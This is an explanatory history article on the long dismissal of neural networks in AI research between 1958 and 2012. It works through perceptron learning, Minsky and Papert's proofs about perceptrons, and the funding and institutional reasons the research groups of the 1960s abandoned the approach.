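# The long dismissal of neural networks in artificial intelligence research before deep learning

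## What happened to neural networks between 1958 and 2012?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and the weights together determine how the system responds to an input. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them on examples until the responses are right or nearly right. Almost everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) is built on such networks, which is a sharp break with earlier decades, as the history column *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM points out.

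For most of the time between the mid-1960s and 2012, leading AI researchers thought neural networks were unpromising. Researchers turned away from them in the 1960s, took them up again in the 1980s, lost interest again in the 1990s, and returned to them within a few years of 2012.

### A small classifier

A program that sorts e-mail into junk and ordinary mail could use a single unit with three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the message contains the word "prize", whether it contains a link, and whether the sender is in the address book. The unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. If the total reaches a fixed number, called the threshold, the unit fires and the message goes to the junk folder.

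Suppose the threshold is 2 and the weights start at 1, 1 and 0. The two training messages both contain "prize" and a link, but one is junk from a stranger and the other is a legitimate message from a friend. After each mistake, a simple rule adjusts the weight of every input that was on, subtracting 1 if the unit fired wrongly and adding 1 if it wrongly failed to fire.

| Message from | Weights (prize, link, address book) | Total | Response | Weights afterwards |
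|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Fires, right | 1, 1, 0 |
| Friend | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Fires, wrong | 0, 0, −1 |
| Stranger | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | Silent, wrong | 1, 1, −1 |
| Friend | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | Silent, right | 1, 1, −1 |
| Stranger | 1, 1, −1 | 2 | Fires, right | 1, 1, −1 |

After two corrections, the unit sorts both messages correctly. Its third weight now reflects that mail from a friend is probably safe, which it learned from the examples rather than from a rule someone wrote. To be useful as a filter, it must also correctly sort messages outside the training set.

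Larger networks have layers of units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* distinguishes input units that receive the data, output units that give the answer, and hidden units in between. In a bigger mail filter, one hidden unit might come to respond to the word "prize" together with a link, and another to a link from an unknown sender. The output unit would then weigh their signals.

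Hidden units make a network more capable but harder to train. The training examples give the correct answer only for the output unit, so when the output is wrong, it is not obvious how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Multilayer networks, which have more than one layer of adjustable weights, came into wide use only after researchers adopted backpropagation in the 1980s. This method calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

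### Symbolic AI and connectionism

A programmer could also write the mail filter as a rule: if the message contains "prize" and the sender is not in the address book, treat it as junk. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit rules like this one, which operate on symbols. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised in the mid-1950s, proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. MYCIN, a forerunner of the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s, had 600 if-then rules for diagnosing blood infections. The Nobel Prize's background article *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe. Learning from examples, by contrast, suits problems too vague for step-by-step instructions, such as recognising objects in a picture.

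Connectionism is the view that neural networks are the best way to build or explain intelligence. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who introduced the perceptron in 1958, already used the word for his own position. He guessed that the brain may retain new connections, which make one response more likely than another, rather than coded images of what it has seen.

The two camps therefore disagreed about the mind as well as about engineering. The symbolic camp held that thinking is the step-by-step manipulation of strings of symbols, much as in a digital computer. Connectionists held that a system's knowledge is spread across its weights, and that in a large network nobody can read it off as a list of sentences. They pointed out that networks cope with noisy input and lose accuracy gradually when units fail, whereas conventional programs tend to break down altogether. Their opponents replied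 that networks learn associations but not the general rules that grammar and reasoning seem to require.

A 1986 neural network that learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs became a test case. Training took about 200 rounds, and along the way the network made the kind of mistake that children make, such as "broked" for "broke". In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected that it did badly on some regular verbs it was not trained on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some connectionists saw no conflict between neural networks and symbol processing, since a brain made of neurons might still run a symbol processor.

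John McCarthy, who belonged to the symbolic side, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later wrote that he had wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-regulation in organisms and machines. Neural network research had grown out of cybernetics. Newell recalled that the symbolic researchers then settled in computer science departments and their rivals in electrical engineering departments.

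### Chronology

The threshold unit is older than AI. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published it in 1943 as a model of the nerve cell. Rosenblatt added training, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a machine with a "retina" of sensory points, a middle group of association units with random connections to the retina, and response units that gave the answer. Experience changed only the strength of the connections from the association units to the response units, so the basic perceptron had a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt also built a hardware version, the Mark I, which had 400 photocells and used electric motors to turn the dials that stored its weights (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018, *Neurons Spike Back*).

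In the early 1960s symbolic and neural network researchers still went to the same conferences. By the middle of the decade the neural network groups were in trouble, partly because nobody had a good way to train multilayer networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of the simplest neural networks, and many readers took it as a verdict on all neural networks. The dates fit poorly with the computer science "lore", as MIT News calls it, that the book killed the field. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) established that two other leading American groups, Bernard Widrow's and the one at the Stanford Research Institute, had already dropped neural networks when the book came out. Rosenblatt was still working on them, but he was short of money and isolated,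 and he died in 1971. A few people carried on individually through the 1970s.

Much of this history comes from people with a stake in it. Papert, for example, complained in *One AI or Many?* that the standard version sounded like a fairy tale, with him as a character, about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

Symbolic AI also had setbacks. Funders cut several of its best-known projects in the early 1970s. It recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, but the market for those then collapsed. Neural networks also came back in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that could restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and others popularized backpropagation, and a group around Rumelhart published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group chose that phrase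 because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs had trained a multilayer network to read zip codes on mail, and banks later used the same technique to check the amounts on cheques.

Researchers began turning away from neural networks for a second time around 1995. Conferences rejected papers on them, and institutional support became rare. Many machine learning researchers preferred the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose training problem has a single best solution that an algorithm can find reliably. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a small circle around them persisted, with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. A graduate student who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 later wrote in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that the course had left the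 impression that neural networks had become a backwater. The Nobel Prize article dates many researchers' loss of interest to the 1990s, whereas MIT News dates the decline to the 2000s.

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a many-layered network in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to identify objects in photographs, and won by a wide margin. Computer vision researchers quickly switched to such networks, and those who worked on speech and text did much the same. The year is a convenient but inexact marker, because a neural network had already won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, with a third of the errors of its nearest non-human competitor. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* cites that win against the claim that the mainstream had largely forsaken neural networks until 2012.

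### Who did the judging

Different people rejected neural networks on the two occasions. In the 1960s, the rejection came from symbolic AI researchers, who had a rival programme to advance, and from the American defence agencies that both camps depended on for money. According to figures from James Fleck cited by Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding granted by the Air Force and by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, between 1964 and 1974. These researchers doubted the whole idea that a machine could reach intelligence by adjusting connections.

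In the 1990s, the critics of neural networks were other machine learning researchers, who agreed that machines should learn from data. Their narrower, more technical objection was that training a neural network was not guaranteed to find the best weights, whereas training a support vector machine (SVM) was.

The change of judges helps explain an oddity in the citation record. Cardon and colleagues compared citations of connectionist and symbolic work in Web of Science, a large index of scientific publications. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, but connectionist work overtook it in the mid-1990s, just as neural networks were losing their standing within machine learning. These trends are compatible because the comparison covers papers from every discipline and sets neural networks against expert systems and logic programming, which were in decline. It doesn't show how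 reviewers for machine learning conferences rated neural networks against SVMs, or whether those reviewers had formed their low opinion independently or inherited some of it from the 1960s.

### Copying or common evidence

Herding means adopting a view or a research direction because others have adopted it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. A driver herds if she leaves the motorway because the cars ahead are leaving, although her own map shows a clear road. Economists have formal models of one version, the information cascade, in which following the others is rational for each person. Common evidence means results available to everyone, which can lead people to the same view even if nobody copies anyone else. If half a city carries umbrellas on a dry day, they probably heard the same mistaken forecast.

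When researchers in a field agree and later turn out to be wrong, they may have copied one another or relied on the same misleading evidence. How much their agreement was worth at the time depends partly on which they did. If a hundred people each check different evidence, their agreement is worth something like a hundred reports, but if they all follow the first person, it is worth one. People who carry umbrellas because they saw the same wrong forecast fall in between. Each of them judged sensibly, but their number adds nothing to the forecast. A better forecast would have exposed the mistake, while asking more of them would not.

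*Perceptrons* illustrates how hard it can be to distinguish herding from a response to common evidence. Its proofs were common evidence, since anyone could read them. But Hinton, who began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that people in the field took the book to mean that neural networks were nonsense, although "it didn't actually say that". A researcher who had worked through the proofs and drew too broad a conclusion was misreading evidence, while one who knew only that everybody considered the matter closed was herding. They would have looked the same from the outside, since neither worked on neural networks.

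This history still matters because governments, journalists and survey organisations now ask machine learning researchers how dangerous AI may become, and there are few closer precedents. The mistake is recent enough that many of the researchers who made it are still working. Three who persisted with neural networks, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work their colleagues had doubted. Those colleagues also misjudged which methods were worth pursuing in their own speciality, where one would expect their judgement to be best.

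## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons, and what did they only guess?

The rule that trained the mail filter is the simplest form of Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. It can also train the threshold by treating it as the weight of an extra input that is always on. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights gets all the training examples right, the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This result is now known as the perceptron convergence theorem.

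The proof treats the weights and the examples as arrows in a space with one dimension per input, and reverses the arrow of each example for which the unit should not fire. A solution is then a direction in which every example arrow extends at least some positive distance γ. Each correction adds an example arrow to the weights, so after n corrections, starting from zero, the weights have moved at least nγ in that direction. But a correction happens only when the example arrow does not form an acute angle with the weights. If no example is longer than R, the squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most R² each time, and after n corrections their length is at most R√n. Since nγ cannot exceed R√n, there can be at most (R/γ)² corrections.

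The theorem applies only when suitable weights exist. Minsky and Papert (1967) started from this condition in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. They wrote that researchers already knew a good deal about how the perceptron learned, so the interesting question was which tasks it could perform at all.

### Exclusive-or

The smallest task out of reach for a single unit is exclusive-or, in which the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, and let the unit fire when the weighted sum exceeds the threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

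- neither input on, unit silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, unit fires: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, unit fires: w₂ > θ
- both on, unit silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training keeps cycling through the same values. For example, suppose both weights start at 0 and the threshold is fixed at 0.5. The unit wrongly fails to fire when only the first input is on, and again when only the second is on, and correcting these errors raises both weights to 1. It then wrongly fires when both inputs are on, and the correction returns both weights to 0.

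Adding one hidden unit lets the network compute exclusive or (XOR). The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and fires when their sum exceeds 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit receives the two inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
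| 0, 0 | Silent | 0 | Silent |
| 1, 0 | Silent | 1 | Fires |
| 0, 1 | Silent | 1 | Fires |
| 1, 1 | Fires | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Silent |

One of the perceptron's association units, with fixed connections to both inputs, can serve as this hidden unit, so it needs no training. The popular summary, that Minsky and Papert proved a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, is therefore true only of a unit connected directly to its inputs. Minsky later complained in an online comment that people who repeated this summary had not read the book.

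### Order and parity

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the whole machine, including its association units, each of which performs a fixed yes-or-no test on the picture. If the tests can be anything, a perceptron with enough of them can carry out any classification perfectly (*Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"*, 2017). Every task becomes trivial, because one of the tests could simply be the answer. Minsky and Papert wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory", and the restriction they cared most about was on how many points of the picture each test could depend on.

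The central concept of *Perceptrons* is the order of a task, which is the smallest number k for which a perceptron can do the task with no association unit connected to more than k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. Recognising a convex figure has order at most 3, because it is enough to check whether the point halfway between each pair of black points is also black. Recognising the outline of a complete circle has order at most 4. If a task has low order, a perceptron can do it by adding up evidence from small groups of points, however large the picture. Limiting the number of connections was also realistic, since each of the 512 association units in Rosenblatt's Mark I could receive connections from at most 40 of the 400 photocells.

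Parity is the task of telling whether an odd number of points is on. With two points, it is exclusive-or. Its order is the number of points in the picture, so at least one association unit must be connected to every point. Minsky and Papert first show that it is enough to consider "masks", units that fire when all of their points are on. Shuffling the points doesn't change whether the number that are on is odd, so if a set of weights works, its average over all shufflings works too. After averaging, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

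The total at the output unit now depends only on n, the number of points that are on. The number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j points out of n, which is a polynomial in n of degree j. The total is therefore a polynomial of degree no higher than the size of the largest mask. To compute parity, the total must be below the threshold at n = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on until every point is on. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so the degree, and therefore the size of the largest mask, must be at least the number of points in the picture. On the Mark I, that would have meant a unit with 400 connections.

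Even a perceptron that has such a unit needs enormous weights to compute parity. One solution gives weight 1 to single points, −2 to pairs, 4 to triples and so on, doubling the weight and switching its sign each time. The −2 in the exclusive-or network is the second weight in this series. The total is then 1 for an odd number of points and 0 for an even number. On 400 points the largest weight would be 2³⁹⁹, a number with 121 digits. Minsky and Papert proved that no other choice of weights for the masks avoids this growth, provided that the totals for odd and even pictures stay a fixed distance apart. They called the effect on learning machines "practically fatal", because a rule that changes weights in small steps needs an exponential number of examples to build up the largest weight. They also calculated that storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of all the even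 pictures. The convergence theorem still holds for parity, so learning would finish in a finite number of steps, but that number can be too large for any machine to complete.

### Connectedness

Parity is an artificial task, and the book's more striking results concern connectedness, meaning whether all the black points of a picture form a single piece. One example is a picture of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The bottom bar is loose if both uprights go up, and the top bar is loose if both go down. The figure is in one piece only when one upright goes up and the other down, so the perceptron must again compute exclusive-or, this time in geometric form.

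Suppose no association unit is wide enough to reach both ends. When both uprights are up, switching the left one must raise the total past the threshold, and so must switching the right one. Switching both raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, because no unit detects both changes, so the perceptron wrongly classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. Minsky and Papert used four figures of this kind to prove that no perceptron with units of limited diameter can recognise connectedness.

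A perceptron whose units are each limited to a fixed number of points still can't always tell whether a picture is in one piece, even if those points can lie anywhere, although this is harder to prove. The proof uses a block of squares with every other row filled. The picture is in one piece only if each row in between contains at least one black square joining the filled rows. An averaging argument like the one for parity then shows that the number of points units must cover grows without limit as the picture gets larger. It grows at least as fast as the cube root of the total number of points, and Minsky and Papert added a note at the proof stage that they had improved this to the square root. According to the 1969 book, a grid of 100 by 100 points with its opposite edges joined would need units that each cover many hundreds of points.

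An ordinary computer program does not have this limitation. The 1967 paper describes one that scans the picture and follows the outlines while keeping track of only two positions at a time, which takes about 27 bits of memory for a 100 by 100 grid. The comparison mattered to the wider dispute because it suggested that some visual tasks are inherently serial and call for the step-by-step methods that symbolic AI favoured.

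The one exception is that a perceptron can detect connectedness if the picture is guaranteed to have no holes. Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, draws attention to this less familiar result, which at first surprised Minsky and Papert themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) explains why it holds. If there are no holes, the changes of direction along the edges of the figure add up to 360 degrees for each separate piece, counting outward curves as positive and inward curves as negative, and every contribution to the sum is local. However, knowing that there are no holes requires knowing that the background is connected, which is the original problem.

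### The guess about more layers

All these theorems concern a single layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed, restricted tests. Minsky and Papert also looked at networks with thresholds at two levels, which they called Gamba machines after the physicist Augusto Gamba, and some of the obstacles disappeared. Computing parity takes only about as many hidden units as there are points. The first hidden unit fires if more than 0 points are on, the second if more than 1 are, and so on, and the output unit adds the results with alternating weights of 1 and −1. This doesn't contradict the theorem on order, because each hidden unit is connected to the whole picture, but the network no longer needs enormous weights.

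Minsky and Papert also proved that joining two tasks of order 1 with "and" or "or" can produce a task of arbitrarily high order. The published proof needed repair, which Bruce and Easdown (2009) supplied in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*. The second level also overcomes this limitation, and a Gamba machine handles Minsky and Papert's example with two hidden units.

Minsky and Papert had no proof that the two-level machine could not recognize connectedness. They were "quite certain" that it would fail on the deeper geometric properties, and conjectured that the number of hidden units it needed would approach the number of closed curves one could draw in the picture. They admitted that they had little basis for these claims. They wrote of such machines, "Unfortunately we do not understand them very well", and their methods of proof did not apply to them.

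Two years later, in the closing chapter of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert extended the pessimism to multilayer networks in general. They listed the attractions of the simple perceptron, including its learning theorem, and saw no reason to suppose that any of them would survive the addition of layers. But they stated their uncertainty quite carefully. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines.

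The chapter gives two reasons for the judgement. The first is that a network without loops, with a limit on the connections at every layer, can compute only tasks of finite order. This is true for a fixed number of layers, but the limit rises quickly as layers are added. A network can compute the parity of 400 points by joining them in pairs with copies of the exclusive-or network above, then joining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 399 copies arranged in nine levels, and no weight is larger than 2. Doubling the number of points requires only one more level. The second reason is that without such limits a network can compute anything, which leaves nothing general to say about it. This explains why a mathematician might prefer to study something else, but it is hardly evidence that such a network would fail to learn.

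Minsky and Papert knew more about the mathematics of perceptrons than almost anyone, but their own work gives reasons to be cautious about their intuitions. They report "many surprises" in working out the order of simple figures. Hollow squares, for example, have order 3, when one would expect to need at least 4 to compare the sides. In the book's introduction, they write that common beliefs about parallel and serial machines were often "drastically wrong" when they examined them closely. Papert recalled in 1988 that it had sometimes taken years to establish whether one of their intuitions was true or seriously flawed. So their intuition about multilayer networks, which nobody had tested, deserved modest weight.

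### What was already known

Researchers in the field already knew about most of the limits. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins published a review of self-organising systems in the Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers that used exclusive-or to illustrate what a single layer could not do. He called the limitations "extremely severe", because the share of logical functions that a single unit can compute approaches zero as inputs are added. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins thought using several layers was the most attractive solution, since they were known to be able to compute any such function, but he wrote that nobody had discovered general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers.

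Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in the same volume, predicted that perceptrons with random connections could "probably never" learn to recognise figures made of two separated parts. Over the next eight years, he and Papert added the proof, the concept of order, and the results on how the difficulty grows with the size of the picture. In 1967 they remarked that the large perceptron literature contained nothing on the scope of the machine's ability. This is fair if it refers to geometric properties such as connectedness, but Hawkins had already covered the abilities of the single layer in general.

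Rosenblatt also openly acknowledged that his simplest machine compared pictures by how much they overlapped, so after learning to recognise a square on the left of its retina, it could not recognise one on the right. It also needed too many association units and took too long to learn. His 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics* lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to efficiently train the connections before the last layer and how long networks with several adjustable layers would take to learn.

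Rosenblatt thought the "most baffling impediments" were separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness, and recognising abstract relations. He described the earlier problems on his list, including training deeper layers, as "mopping-up" operations in areas where some success was known to be possible. He was right that deeper layers could be trained, but the field had no widely used method for doing so until the 1980s. He was probably too relaxed about this problem, which mattered most, and Minsky and Papert were too pessimistic about it.

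### Block's reply

David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, argued in a 1970 review that *Perceptrons* had mistaken the first step of a research programme for the whole programme. Perceptron researchers had studied the simple perceptron first because it was simple, and had welcomed the convergence theorem because it showed that even the most basic network could improve with training. Nobody took that machine for a serious model of the brain, and Block admitted that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse. The researchers were interested in networks with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. Block wrote that they regarded the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as "the final structure". Bernard Widrow later made much the same criticism, saying that the mathematics was good but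 the definition of a perceptron was too narrow for the results to matter to his work.

Block also questioned the choice of tasks. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, nor can they easily tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Block argued that failing such tasks did not count against Rosenblatt's machine, since Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception. Minsky and Papert partly concede the point when they remark that only the most advanced animals can grasp connectedness. But people can count the dots or trace the line if they take their time, and a machine meant to be intelligent must find some way to do the same. Block's defence also fails for the limitation that Rosenblatt himself had stressed, because people easily recognise a square that has moved from left to right.

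The mathematics supported Minsky and Papert on the simple perceptron, as perceptron researchers conceded, but it supported neither side's expectations about learning in multilayer networks. Block could only promise a training method for them. Known results did support his view of what such networks could compute with the right weights, since Hawkins had pointed out in 1961 that several layers suffice for any function and the 1967 paper had solved parity with two. A reader in 1970 who accepted every theorem in the book had good reason to give up on the simple perceptron, but no proof that the rest of neural network research was a dead end.

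Minsky never accepted that later networks had overturned the book. He argued in his online comment that backpropagation refuted none of the theorems, because almost all of them concern whether suitable weights exist, regardless of how they are found. That is correct, but it doesn't support the book's guess about multilayer networks. In a 2011 interview, *The problem with perceptrons*, he called it a "false rumor" that neural networks had escaped the limits, and said that counting the objects in a picture requires a machine with internal loops. His paper with Papert had shown that two levels of threshold units can recognise any set of pictures on a grid of fixed size, given one hidden unit for each picture. That construction is far too large for most purposes, so his objection can only be about how many units a practical network would need. For connectedness, the paper had offered only a conjecture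 about that number.

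## Why did researchers and funders leave neural networks in the 1960s?

Two of the three main American groups had changed direction before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. In the popular story, Rosenblatt promised too much, Minsky and Papert exposed him in the book, and funders moved to symbolic AI. The best evidence against this story comes from the thesis of the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who travelled around the United States in the autumn of 1989 interviewing people from the research groups, two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, and Minsky. They were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and their memories were not always exact. Widrow, for instance, recalled that his colleague Marcian Hoff left to join Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel did not exist until 1968. Publications from the time do confirm the general order of events.

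### Widrow's group

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked with a threshold unit called the adaline. Widrow and Hoff trained it with the least mean squares (LMS) algorithm, which they had found in 1959. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer, whereas LMS changes them in proportion to the difference between the weighted total, before the threshold is applied, and its target value.

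The group's larger machine, the madaline, fed the same input to several adalines and combined their answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. Because that rule was fixed, Widrow could work out how to train the adalines. If two of three adalines gave the wrong answer, correcting one was enough to change the majority, and the natural choice was the one that needed the smallest adjustment.

This reasoning fails when the second layer also has adjustable weights, because an error could then come from either layer. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure that first tried to correct the output by adjusting as few first-layer units as possible, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. He reported success with a network of three adalines feeding a fourth, but the procedure was not guaranteed to work on larger networks, and the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that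 they had tried again and again, and he gave this failure as the main reason he stopped.

Meanwhile, LMS was succeeding in other fields. Widrow used it in antennas that automatically became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal, and published the work in 1967. Each antenna was in effect connected to a single adaline without its threshold, and Widrow could prove mathematically that the system would work. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team used adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines, and others there used them to cancel echoes. Widrow recalled that he moved toward the antenna work because it delighted him, while neural networks frustrated him.

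In his account, funders and Minsky had little to do with his departure. He had tried for years to train two layers and failed, and he had a better use for the part of his work that had succeeded. His group's departure is the easiest of the three to explain by evidence he had gathered himself.

### The Stanford Research Institute

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a similar machine, Minos, and ran into the same difficulty. Nils Nilsson, a leading member of the group, wrote in a 1965 book that nobody knew an efficient way to train both layers at once. Rosen called this the "most critical" problem and said everyone was aware of it. Nilsson told Olazaran that he still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone about as far as it could.

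The group's money was also running out, and its members were becoming interested in symbolic AI. In 1963 Larry Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had described a program that turned photographs of simple blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of shapes. The program impressed the SRI researchers, who also worked on vision. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. According to Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, the group was by then thinking mainly about computer programs rather than networks.

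Rosen gathered about 15 to 25 people to choose a project that would take them into "the main fields of artificial intelligence". After three or four months of meetings, they settled on a mobile robot, later named Shakey, which could find its way around a room full of large blocks. Rosen needed another year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it, partly because he had to convince people who disliked perceptrons. ARPA then supported the work for six or seven years. Three of the researchers published the route-finding algorithm A* in 1968, and it soon became a standard method, according to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM.

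Minsky probably had some influence on the SRI group's decision to leave neural networks. He had consulted for SRI a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". But Rosen also said that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". A stalled machine, a shrinking budget and an attractive alternative all gave the group reasons to leave, and the interviews do not show which mattered most. According to the interviews, the group left about three years before *Perceptrons* was published.

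### Rosenblatt

Rosenblatt stayed in the field, and in his last years he was working on a perceptron called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. He planned for it to combine sight, hearing and speech, so that it could notice a mouse running across the room and announce what it was. The equipment filled a large room at Cornell University. His other interests included experiments on transferring memories between rats and a method for detecting planets around other stars.

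Rosenblatt failed to get the money for a large perceptron project. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that its funding for such work was around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money because he was doing traditional science and could not offer large practical benefits. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out.

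Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for Rosenblatt's grant in the late 1950s and early 1960s, doubted that more money would have helped. He thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the technology of the time, and remembered a general feeling that the device worked in a simple way but had no future. Yovits also said that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance, because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War. The Office of Naval Research was still able to work with him, and the interviews do not establish that the lack of a clearance was why ARPA did not.

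Another explanation is that military funding tightened. At a tribute in July 1971, shortly after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident, the Cornell biologist Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants only a few years before. O'Brien called him a victim of the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that limited its research spending to work with direct military relevance. His figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, unless it includes other agencies or Rosenblatt's other projects. The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt at the end of his life, but it came too late to explain why he could not get a large grant in the mid-1960s, or why the two groups in California left.

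Rosenblatt's group was therefore the only one of the three still able to answer *Perceptrons*. His former collaborator Block wrote the reply, and Olazaran found very little about how Rosenblatt reacted.

### Money and computers

By the early 1960s, ARPA, a US government agency created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, had begun to build up a few centres of excellence in AI. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of ARPA money and later returned to its faculty to run a project that included Minsky's group. ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a requirement for specific results, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, so a researcher outside this circle could not win funding simply by submitting a better proposal.

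The three symbolic centres' share of the money is less certain than Cardon and colleagues suggest. They put it at 75%, citing the sociologist James Fleck, but the passage from Fleck's 1982 study that Olazaran quotes gives 75% as ARPA's share of all American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Fleck adds that ARPA preferred to concentrate its resources in a few places, which still supports the general picture of a rich symbolic establishment. Haigh writes that most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, and that Carnegie Mellon was not initially in the same league.

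The money also bought computers, which were too expensive for most groups. Symbolic researchers at the favoured centres had early access to large digital machines and, from 1960, a programming language designed for manipulating symbols. The SRI group did not get a computer for simulating its networks until 1964, late in the life of Minos. The neural network machines stored their weights as continuously variable quantities, much as analog computers did, but by about 1965 most customers preferred digital computers.

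In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote that modern computers had allowed the symbolic approach to advance rapidly, while neural network researchers still lacked some of the mathematics they needed. Better computers would have let these researchers try more ideas, but they would still have needed a way to train the deeper layers. It is therefore hard to say how much longer they would have kept looking for one with ARPA's support, or whether they would have found it.

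Symbolic researchers also strongly influenced what newcomers read. In 1963, six years before *Perceptrons*, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers. They left out neural networks because they considered progress there "barely discernible", whereas the symbolic approach had made tangible progress. *Communications of the ACM* suggests that, because there were no textbooks, their choices must have had an outsized effect on AI courses, especially at less prominent universities.

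### Publicity and rivalry

The claim that Rosenblatt brought the reaction on himself goes back to July 1958, when he and the Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. He showed a simulation on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. It correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field for 97 of 100 randomly placed squares. This was an easy task for a machine that compared pictures by how much they overlapped. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared in random positions.

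The New York Times nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the newspaper also attributed bold predictions to him, including that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. In 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Yovits defended the publicity, saying that a government agency needed to show the public how their taxes were being spent.

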